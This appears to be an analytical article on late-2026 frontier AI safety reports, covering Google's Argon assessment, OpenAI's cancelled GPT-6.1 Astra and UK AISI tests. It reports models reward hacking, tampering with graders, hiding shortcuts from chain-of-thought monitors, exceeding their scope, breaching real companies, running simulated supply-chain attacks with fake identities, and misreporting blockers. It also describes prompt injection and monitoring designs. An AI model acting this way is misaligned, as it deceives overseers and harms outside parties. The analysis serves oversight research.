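Google judges its models by its own rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out procedures for handling severe risks from highly capable models. Google published the first version in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026, so Google almost certainly set these rules before it had any of Argon's final test results.

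The framework's upper thresholds are called critical capability levels (CCLs). Its lower ones, tracked capability levels (TCLs), let Google follow a worrying ability before it becomes critical. Google assessed Argon against both sets of thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't easily stop it. For cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people, Google assessed only the CCLs.

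Google's assessment begins with threat models, which describe who might cause harm, how they might do it, and where an AI model's help would make a difference. Google then tests the model for the abilities that would provide that help. Testers have to try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, because a determined attacker would do the same. This process is called elicitation. A model that fails a task with a careless prompt may succeed with better tools and more attempts.

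If a model reaches a critical level, Google needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If a model could help an amateur with a dangerous laboratory step, for example, Google might argue that the model refuses such requests, that skilled testers rarely got around the refusals, and that the company would notice anyone who kept trying and close their account. Each claim needs its own evidence and can be checked separately.

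### What "cannot rule out" commits Google to

Google said it could not rule out that Argon had reached either critical level, which is a weaker claim than saying it had. Google still has to treat Argon as though it had reached the level, which means adding safeguards and making the safety case for them.

This rule is sensible because the tests are better at showing that a model is safe than at showing that it is dangerous. A model that does badly after thorough elicitation is probably below the threshold, but success in a simulation doesn't prove that a model could cause the same harm in the real world. Google could find out only with much more realistic tests, and in biology some of those would be dangerous. Treating an unclear result as a positive one lets Google act without waiting for an answer.

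Under this rule, however, a model just below the threshold and a model far above it could get the same verdict. Someone who reads only the verdict can't tell how much risk the safeguards have to reduce, and would need the test results to get an idea.

Google's safety case for Argon differs by version. For the public version, Google can point to refusals and blocked requests. The version for security defenders in the Fairwind Program has no cyber guardrails, so its safety case has to rely on Google's background checks and on the partners' control over who uses it.

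### Twelve simulated attacks out of twelve

The report's clearest evidence is on cyberattacks. In Google's tests, Argon carried out all 12 simulated attacks from beginning to end, while the previous generation completed five.

End-to-end tests are more informative here than tests of single skills. A model that is good at finding flaws may still get stuck when it has to use one to gain access and then use that access to reach its goal. An expert could help it continue, but an amateur couldn't. When a model completes the whole sequence, the person directing it needs much less skill, so many more people could carry out an attack.

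A perfect score also means that the test has become too easy. Google can no longer use these 12 attacks to tell Argon from a much stronger model, so if Carbon also completed all 12, the result wouldn't show whether it was more dangerous. Twelve attacks are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. If every attack were equally hard, a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still get a perfect score about once in 20 tries. This uncertainty makes little difference to the verdict, because even a 78% success rate on full attacks is plainly a concern.

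According to Google DeepMind's model card, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity in February, an early warning set below the critical level, but had not reached the critical level. Less than eight months later, Google could no longer say that its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, was below the critical level.

Google's own safeguards need to work even though GPT-6 Astra was already on sale when Argon was released. Astra scored slightly higher on two tests of exploiting security flaws, which is some reason to think Argon's release added little danger. But any company that isn't the first to reach a given level of capability could make the same argument, and Argon gives attackers a second set of safeguards to try. A person whom OpenAI has blocked may have more success with Google.

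### Biology, and why web search is the comparison

Google found that Argon gave measurable gains over web search in two biology scenarios. Web search is the right comparison because much of biology is already public, and a model that only repeats public information adds little risk. The risk comes from helping people do things they couldn't have done without the model, for example by finding the relevant fact among thousands of papers or explaining why an experiment failed.

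A measurable gain may still be small. It might save an expert some time without bringing the goal within an amateur's reach, and anyone attempting it would still need practical skill, equipment and materials. But Google's earlier models could more easily be compared to a good library, and that comparison no longer holds for these two scenarios. Google was therefore right not to rule out the critical level.

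The report also has a section on whether Argon detected that it was being tested and deliberately did worse. This is a particular problem for tests of dangerous knowledge, because a model with safety training may recognise such questions and answer vaguely, which testers could mistake for a lack of knowledge. Someone who later got around the safety training would find the model more capable than the tests had suggested.

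Google can't remove the model's knowledge of biology without losing uses such as enzyme design. Its safeguards instead have to separate good uses from bad ones as requests come in, which is harder.

### The safeguards, and what outside testers got past

Google trained Argon to refuse dangerous requests, such as writing code to exploit a flaw or helping to make a biological weapon. Dragan and Popa reported that Google now blocks more prompts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics than it did with earlier models. This is an improvement if the additional prompts were dangerous, but Google could also block more by refusing legitimate biologists. It would be more useful to know how many dangerous requests Google blocks for each harmless one.

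Refusals alone are not enough because people try to trick models into ignoring their training (jailbreaking). Google added three layers of protection that work while the model is in use. The first checks each request in the context of the conversation, so it can flag a harmless-looking question that follows several suspicious ones. The second uses components inside the system to detect harmful input that looks innocent. The third monitors the model's reasoning and ends the conversation if that reasoning becomes a problem.

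The three layers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons, because otherwise a single trick could defeat them all. For instance, a disguised request may get past the first check, but the model has to infer what the person really wants in order to help, and the monitor may then spot the danger in the model's reasoning.

Google tested the safeguards in two ways. Coverage tests check whether they recognise the kinds of requests they are supposed to stop, and robustness tests check whether they hold when someone tries to get around them. Outside testers did some of this work. In biology, they got Argon to help with less than 1% of the sub-tasks they tested, the smaller steps that make up a dangerous project.

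That is a strong result, particularly because it came from people outside Google. But it is an average over many sub-tasks, and an average can hide the failure that matters most. If testers find separate tricks for a few steps, an attacker still has to find many more to complete a project, whereas a single general trick would work on every step. The low figure suggests that these testers didn't find one, but real attackers will have more time and can share what they learn.

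So Google also monitors use after launch and takes action against accounts. This probably works better against someone who needs many attempts than against someone who already has a trick that works.

Prompt injection is a separate danger that threatens ordinary customers. Someone plants a command in a web page, a piece of code or an email, such as an order to send private files elsewhere, and an agent that reads it may follow it. The user may never see the command. In Google's tests, Argon followed such commands in 0.7% of cases, according to Dragan and Popa.

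A 0.7% risk is small for a single email, but attackers can plant as many commands as they like. If an agent met 100 of them, each with an independent 0.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one working would be about 50%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one version of a command will probably resist a close copy, so the true figure could be much lower. Even so, a company should not give an agent access to its payments or confidential files on the assumption that the agent will always ignore planted commands.

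### Loss of control

Google's chapter on loss of control covers danger from the model itself, whereas the tests described so far cover danger from people. It is the longest chapter in the report, running from page 63 to past page 90, and it includes Google's finding that AI had not significantly sped up the company's research as a whole.

Google gave Argon 15 challenges in stealth and situational awareness, and the model passed 14. Stealth is the ability to act without the people or programs in charge noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested and who can see its work. Passing is worrying because a model would need both abilities to work against its developers without getting caught.

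A developer can give three broad kinds of reasons for thinking that a model won't do this. The model may be unable to, it may have no tendency to, or the safeguards around it may stop it even if it tries. Inability is the most reassuring reason, because it doesn't require anyone to know what the model would do if it had the chance. In 2025, developers could still argue inability for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Argon passed 14 of 15 challenges, so Google can hardly make that argument for it and has to rely mostly on the other two.

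The best evidence about Argon's tendencies comes from honeypot tests, in which a model appears to have a real opportunity to do something forbidden without anyone noticing. Google found no sabotage in these tests. Frequent sabotage would have been an obvious reason not to release Argon.

But Argon's situational awareness makes the honeypot result less reassuring than it would be for a weaker model. A honeypot only tests unobserved behaviour if the model doesn't detect that it is being observed, and Argon is good at detecting this. A model that recognises the test may behave well because it is being watched, whether or not it has secret plans. Google can improve its testing by making honeypots more realistic, or by looking at how models behave in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise.

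Google did find some bad behaviour of a more ordinary kind. Argon attempted reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the work, at a rate of 2% on coding tests. On rare occasions during training, it also tampered with the process that graded its work.

If a customer's work resembled the tests, a rate of 2% would mean about 20 attempted shortcuts in every 1,000 jobs. Many would be only a nuisance, but a shortcut is meant to look like success, so a busy engineer may accept the result. Argon's long tasks also make it harder to check every step. Such findings can now decide whether a company releases a model, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra.

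In response, according to Dragan and Popa, Google trained Argon to respect the boundaries of the system it works in, report bad results honestly, and stop to ask a person for confirmation. It also built a monitor that reads an agent's actions and chain of thought in real time and tries to block violations before they happen. This is a form of AI control, the practice of designing safeguards that should work even if the model can't be trusted.

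### Three companies breached in a May test

On 19 September, 11 days before Google announced Argon, Schoon (2026) reported in *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* that Gemini had gained internet access during a test in May and breached the security of three companies. Google confirmed this after an investigation by the Wall Street Journal.

This had happened to other companies too. Schoon mentions incidents involving Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI, whose models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

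The Gemini incident does not necessarily show harmful intent. Models in cybersecurity tests are usually told to attack something, so Gemini may have been following its instructions in the wrong place, but the companies were still breached. An agent that does not check where it is operating can do real harm without trying to deceive anyone, and Google's honeypot tests for sabotage would not necessarily detect this failing. Training the model to respect system boundaries addresses the problem more directly.

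The incident also suggests that the results of the 12 simulated attacks are relevant to real networks. An earlier Gemini model had already got into three real companies, and Argon did far better than the previous generation in the simulations. The simulated networks may be easier to attack than well-defended real ones, which may have security staff watching for intruders, but many companies' networks are not well defended.

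The practical lesson for Google is that dangerous tests need reliable barriers. A mistake in the test set-up can do more damage when the model is stronger, and a laboratory has to run its most demanding tests before it knows how strong the model is.

### When training penalised written reasoning

The most interesting result in the report concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Google, like other developers, uses it to see what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers. If an agent writes that it can't solve a problem and will make the test pass some other way, the monitor doesn't have to deduce this from the code.

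This works only as long as the model keeps writing such things down. Google discovered that it had accidentally penalised written reasoning in training. To find out what effect such a penalty has, it examined a small training run that was not part of any model it released. Cheng (2026) quoted the main figures from the result in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* four days after Argon's public release.

Over the run, the frequency of hacking-related words fell by 61%, but the features of the model's solutions that indicate reward hacking increased by 26%. A developer who looked only at the word frequency would have wrongly thought that the training was going well. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

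The table puts these figures on a common scale, starting from 100 shortcuts. The conversion treats the number of shortcuts as rising in proportion to the signs of hacking in the solutions, which is only roughly true.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| Hacking-related words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

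On these assumptions, silent shortcuts became about four times as common, while the number that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Words about shortcuts fell much further, so the model seems to have learned to write less about them even when it still mentioned them.

The cause is how reinforcement learning works. Suppose a model takes the same shortcut in two attempts at a task, and admits it in its reasoning for only one of them. If the reasoning counts towards the score, the attempt with the admission scores lower, and training strengthens the other attempt, in which the model took the shortcut without admitting it. The model therefore learns to leave out the admission, but the penalty itself doesn't teach it to solve the task properly.

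In a similar run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than additional training, caused the model's silence about hacking. The comparison is less helpful in explaining the 26% rise in hacking, because models can learn more shortcuts in training whether or not anyone penalises their reasoning.

These figures come from one small run, so they can't establish how often Argon hides a shortcut, but they fit earlier research. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reported that a small amount of training against a monitor of the reasoning could make agents more capable and better aligned. With too much of this training, the agents learned to hide their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. OpenAI put this pressure on the reasoning deliberately, while Google's result suggests that a developer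 can get a similar effect by mistake.

Even a perfect monitor that read only the model's reasoning would have missed 11% of the shortcuts at the start of Google's run and 36% at the end. It would also have raised fewer alarms as the problem got worse. Two of Google's safeguards for Argon read the model's reasoning, the last of the three layers against jailbreaks and the misalignment monitor. The misalignment monitor also reads the agent's actions, and Google's finding is a good argument for doing so, because a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention still leaves traces in the code.

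The obvious remedy is to keep the reasoning out of the score. *CoT Monitoring* calls this a "monitorability tax", because the developer gives up a training method that might improve the model in order to keep its reasoning readable. Google's comparison run suggests that this works, at least on a small scale, but it may not be enough. *Monitoring Monitorability*, another OpenAI paper, lists other causes that could make reasoning less informative, such as rewarding a model for brevity or using new designs that don't write out their reasoning.

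Google may have particular reason to be careful. Cheng also pointed to results on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well a model can control its written reasoning. In October, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher than all current models, and even weaker Gemini models scored higher than OpenAI's. A high score is bad for monitoring, since a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave things out of it. The benchmark didn't exist when Google released 3.1 Pro in February, so nobody knew then how high it would score.

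### Google as its own examiner

The obvious objection to these findings is that Google assessed its own model. It wrote the thresholds, chose most of the tests, ran them, and decided that the safeguards were good enough. It did so when it badly needed a flagship, and the US government's early access to the model was voluntary.

The objection applies more strongly to some of Google's conclusions than to others. Google had no commercial reason to report that its model completed every simulated attack, or that it could not rule out a critical level in two domains. The chain-of-thought finding was embarrassing, and few outsiders would have noticed if Google had left it out. These results deserve a good deal of trust because reporting them did not serve Google's commercial interests. Google did have an interest in concluding that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for a public launch, so an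 outside check would be most useful there.

Independent external testers did check some of Google's work. The report has sections on their testing for CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and the figure of less than 1% in biology came from them. But it has no such section for its assessments of the critical levels for loss of control, of the risks from AI research, or of loss of control as a whole. The evidence in those parts is also the hardest to interpret, because it depends on whether a model that is good at recognising tests behaved naturally in them. An outside group could test those conclusions properly if it had access to Google's monitors and training records, similar to the access METR had to Anthropic's internal data.

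Google discloses much more than it did in the spring of 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international AI safety meetings. Google also would not say, when asked directly, whether it had given the model to government evaluators in the United States or Britain. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the magazine that nobody would accept this approach for cars or planes, whose makers must investigate safety before selling them.

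Google then published a six-page model card. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its information on safety tests "meager", according to Fortune. A Google spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had gone back on its commitments, and promised a more detailed technical report when the final version came out.

On 28 April 2025 Google added a mention of "third party external testers" without identifying them. In the reports it published from then until June, Google neither named the testers nor said whether governments had taken part, according to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. If Google had named the testers, readers could have asked them how long they had with the model and whether Google restricted what they could try.

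| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First safety document | Almost a month after public release | Within four days of public release |
| Length | Six pages | More than 90 pages |
| Outside testing | Not mentioned at first, then in a phrase | Separate sections for three kinds of misuse |
| Government testing | No answer to reporters | Google said it took part in a US process |

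The comparison of length is a little unfair, since a model card is meant to be short and Google had promised a longer document. The previous generation's report is a better comparison. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, covered CBRN, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, but described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. Eleven months later, the Gemini 4 Argon report included a full assessment of loss of control, with a separate part on alignment and several pages on the assumptions behind its conclusions.

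The report's timing is better than in 2025, but Google still gave outsiders access to Argon before the public could read why Google considered this safe. Fairwind partners, the first outsiders to use the model in its least restricted form, received it on 30 September, and the report is dated October.

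## OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, two days before Google announced Argon, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal had broken the news earlier that day. OpenAI had meant to launch the model in October, but it fell just short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The timing was awkward because OpenAI held its annual developer conference the next day.

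OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it. Headlines such as Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) could give the wrong impression, because companies usually "pull" products that people already use. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), the model would have gone into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The version number adds to the confusion, because OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, the everyday model of the same generation, that September.

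Customers didn't get the upgrade they had been expecting, but GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. OpenAI also put that model to a new use in "dots", always-on agents that run on it. The company added a section on dots to its system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) on 29 September, according to the card's change log.

### The faults OpenAI named

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to reporters, saying the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done. According to Ray, the model was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back for further directions. OpenAI also regarded the model's level of deception as high. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, described this deception as not telling people about actions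 the model had or hadn't taken.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to correct one faulty report in a sales database. An agent that stays within scope corrects the report and leaves the rest of the database alone. If it finds an administrator's password that would make the job easier, it asks before using it. If it couldn't check the new figures, it tells the manager. Honest reporting matters most when an agent exceeds its scope or uses access without asking, because the manager can undo an unauthorised change only if someone notices it. This is why Jackson called deception and overreach "a potentially dangerous combination".

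More caution would not fully solve the problem. Jain said there was a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model runs into difficulties. An agent that gives up whenever a file is missing or a command fails is safe but not very useful. Developers therefore train agents to keep trying, and some of that training may also reward getting around deliberate barriers. This could be why a newer and presumably more capable model did worse than its predecessor, though OpenAI has not published an explanation.

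### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra

On the day of the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published worrying results about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was still selling. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test for attacks in which someone gets harmful code into a shared software project, and everyone who installs the project receives it. In earlier incidents, AI agents had attacked real outside targets, sometimes in this way, when told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same.

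The institute ran this kind of evaluation on the model before its public release. Other language models simulated everything the agent came across, so nothing it did could reach a real system. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block unauthorised attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them. The results therefore show the model's tendencies and probably overstate what it could carry out in normal use.

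GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 never did so, on a smaller set of tests. In a typical run, Astra wrote malicious code and created fake identities to submit it for human review. Sometimes it also argued against accurate security reviews. The model was deceiving the simulated people whose job was to stop it, which is much more serious than straying over an unclear boundary.

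AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to set off the behaviour and told the model more clearly that anything not on the list was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). Companies can therefore reduce the risk considerably by spelling out an agent's limits, but 8% is still a high rate for a model that has just been told what is out of scope.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The only reply available was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that no human had written it. Astra was never clearly refused permission in the test, but companies do leave agents running unattended, and a model that treats an automatic reply as consent isn't safe to use that way. Jain described a similar fault in GPT-6.1 Astra.

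AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have recognised the simulation. This could explain some of its behaviour, because a model that believes nothing is real may see an attack as part of the exercise. According to Jackson, Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, replied that Astra's reasoning about this was uncertain and that "it still attacks, including targets it stated were real".

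OpenAI had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same two models. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, said the new model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's launch post gave figures from a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI had designed the test after its models broke into Hugging Face.

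| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the permitted target on a hard or impossible task | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misalignment in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | (baseline) | About half as many |
| Complete supply-chain attack during a simulated cyber evaluation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first and last rows probably contradict each other because the model had learned to behave well in situations like the Hugging Face incident but not in the ones AISI invented. Safeguards don't explain the difference, because OpenAI also ran its test without the safeguards it uses in its products. The 54,000 tasks are probably the best guide to ordinary office or coding work. AISI's result is more informative about unfamiliar situations, and it comes from an organisation that wasn't selling the model.

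### OpenAI's separate pauses in training

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results on alignment tests. The cancellation came in the middle of a training pause that had a different cause. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after failing to contain a research model, which had gained limited internet access during development, as the company explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

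OpenAI had also announced a pause on 18 August, for another reason. It had found that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

These decisions do share a background. Kobie recounts that by late September, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. After that, OpenAI would have struggled to defend releasing a model that was more likely than the last one to exceed its instructions and hide what it had done.

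### Did the cancellation help Google?

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra probably kept Argon level with OpenAI's best model for a few weeks. Google compared Argon with GPT-6 Astra, and the two tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52, only a point below GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.1 Astra would very likely have scored above 53 and broken the tie. This is an inference from the rest of the family, since OpenAI published no results for the cancelled model.

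OpenAI released its next Astra on 17 November, 48 days after Google announced Argon and 35 days after its public release. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October as planned, OpenAI would have had a new flagship 17 to 47 days sooner. During that extra time, Google could still compare Argon with a September model and accurately describe that model as OpenAI's best on the market.

The benefit was limited, because Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were already ahead of Argon on the same index. Disappointed customers may not have turned to Google either, since Jackson reported that users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic.

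The cancellation also did not bring Google closer to matching OpenAI's unreleased models. OpenAI still had GPT-6.1 Astra and could study, improve and build on it. Judged by the models that laboratories hold internally, Google was probably behind OpenAI on the day it announced Argon, even though the two companies' public flagships were level.

No source shows that Google timed its announcement to take advantage of the news. The closest is a remark by Jackson, published the day before, that trailing companies including Google had "huge incentives" to push past safety concerns and release their models. This is a reasonable point about motive, but it isn't evidence about the timing.

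The available evidence suggests that Google had planned the launch earlier. Artificial Analysis published a full set of results for Argon on 30 September, so it must have had the model beforehand. Google was also already taking part in the US government's early-access process. It could hardly have arranged all this in two days. If Google chose the date with OpenAI in mind, the developer conference on 29 September is a likelier reason, because people knew about it in advance. Google also doesn't seem to have hurried the second stage, since it gave security defenders as long a head start with Argon as it later did with Carbon.

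### One company cancelled, the other released

Both companies found that a new model overreached or cheated. OpenAI cancelled its model. Google had seen Argon attempt shortcuts in 2% of coding tests and, rarely, tamper with its own grading during training, but released it after further training and with a monitor. There is little evidence that OpenAI was more careful or that Argon was better behaved.

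Google had a much stronger commercial reason than OpenAI to decide that its safeguards were good enough. It had already cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, so without Argon its best model would have been Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it told the press that it would use the cancelled model's base for later versions of GPT-6, so it kept the most expensive part of the work.

The cancellation still hurt OpenAI, which had to face developers the next day without its new flagship while preparing for an expected stock market listing. Jackson expected some people to suspect that a company gains attention by calling its own model too dangerous to release, and answered that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which OpenAI must have noticed. That reply is fairly convincing, and OpenAI deserves credit for the decision.

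The companies also seem to have applied different standards. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor. A rule that each model must be at least as well aligned as the last one prevents decline, but it doesn't ensure good alignment if the earlier model was poorly aligned, and AISI's test suggests that GPT-6 Astra was not very well aligned. Under Google's framework, safeguards must bring the risk down to an acceptable level, so Google could in principle release a model that behaved worse than the previous one if its monitoring were strong enough. OpenAI's rule is easier for outsiders to check, provided the company publishes both models' scores, which it didn't do here.

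The published figures are not enough to determine which model was better aligned. Reports of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation describe its behavior but give no scores. Google's 2% figure is the rate of shortcuts on coding tests, while OpenAI's complaints were about exceeding authority and misreporting. A model that rarely cheats on coding tests might still readily use a password it shouldn't, or vice versa. Even a score from one of OpenAI's tests would be hard to compare with Google's, because the tasks, tools and definition of a violation would differ.

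GPT-6 Astra scored 0% in OpenAI's test and 29.2% in AISI's. Since one model's results can differ this much between tests, comparing different models on different tests is of very little use.

A common test would be far better, and AISI has largely built one. It could run Argon through the same simulated evaluations, with Google's safeguards off, and compare the result with the 29.2%. But AISI's September results covered only OpenAI's models, and its list of posts up to late October includes no similar test of Argon. The cancelled model would be harder to include, because OpenAI would have to give AISI a model it had decided not to release.

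Jackson argued from the episode that governments should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because private companies have every reason to be reckless. A company does know its own model best, and a government office without good tests might only slow things down. But AISI found a serious problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. It published the finding 25 days after OpenAI had put the model on sale, too late for public knowledge of the problem to affect the decision to release it.

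### GPT-6.2 Astra and what OpenAI had fixed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, together with a new Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra as the company's new frontier model, meant for the hardest projects, and promised better results from fewer output tokens. The model probably shares its base with GPT-6.1 Astra, given what OpenAI said in September about reusing it.

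OpenAI claimed only a partial fix. According to its safety summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those that measure work as an agent, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this problem, headed "Blocker Deception". An agent with this fault might report that it had moved a company's records to a new system without mentioning that it could not open some of them.

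If GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within scope, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about as good, then OpenAI had fixed most of the overreach. But misreporting, which had contributed to GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation in September, was still present in some form in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks later. The misreporting may have become much milder, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra.

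Two of the company's other findings make the good results less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz argued that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so equal scores may hide a decline. The concern is reasonable and applies equally to Google's honeypot tests of Argon.

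By November, the two companies' decisions looked more alike. OpenAI released a model with a fault it knew about and relied partly on heavier monitoring to limit the risk, roughly as Google had done with Argon.

### What GPT-6.2 Astra did to Google's standing

The new model's most widely quoted result was 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments. No model had scored 100% on it before. ARC Prize verified the score, and Mowshowitz quoted its figures in a separate post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The figures for the older model come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

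| | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, a model exploring an environment carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. Customers can use OpenAI's models in much the same way, so the higher scores aren't artificial, but the standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies. It also shows the improvement more clearly, because GPT-6.2 Astra gained 7.6 points on it, while scores on the adapted set-up were already almost at the maximum.

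ARC Prize appears to have published no scores for Argon, so these results don't allow a direct comparison with Google. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, allows a rough one. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on it (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Adding that to GPT-6 Astra's 73.1% in Google's November table gives about 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 69.0% for Argon. The two companies may have used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain the whole nine-point gap.

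By then Carbon had replaced Argon as Google's best model, and Neon came out the next day. The new Astra therefore ended Argon's tie with OpenAI's flagship, but it didn't show that Google as a whole had fallen behind again. A later British test doesn't settle that either, because it included no Google model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models, with their safeguards off, broke into a realistic simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in.

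GPT-6.2 Astra reduced Google's price advantage. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra. A job with 200,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens now costs $3.60 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $1.80 with Carbon at the December price. Google still charges half as much per token, but OpenAI also cut the number of tokens its model needs. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. The lower token price alone would have cut the cost by only a fifth, so the model must have used well under half as many tokens.

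At full price, Argon had already cost more per task than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. If OpenAI's saving carries over to other work, a customer who chooses Google for its low token prices could pay more for each finished job. GPT-6.2 Sol also made OpenAI a stronger competitor for cheaper work. It costs $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as Argon's introductory price, which was due to expire 13 days later. According to Rojas, it nearly matches the new Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, the coding test on which Argon had fallen furthest behind OpenAI.

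## Anthropic's Claude models as the other measure

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, eight days before Google announced Argon. Argon drew level with OpenAI's flagship on the Artificial Analysis index, but Opus 5.5 was already ahead of both. Comparing Google only with OpenAI would therefore overstate its return to the frontier.

Opus had been the class below Fable in Anthropic's range, but the new Opus upset that order. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported that it largely outscored Fable 5.1, which was only a few weeks older and cost two and a half times as much. Anthropic's own claim, in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), was more modest: the model performed at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work". These were the main Claude models in early October:

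| Model | Who could use it | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Subscribers on the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans, and developers | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The general public | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted users, such as security teams | $10 | $50 |

Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the class below Opus.

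Anthropic released Fable 5, its first public Mythos-class model, less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were good enough for such a release (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

By October, Mythos, the restricted version, was no longer Anthropic's strongest model in every respect. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off beat Mythos 5.1 by three to six points on two cybersecurity tests and a protein design test, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

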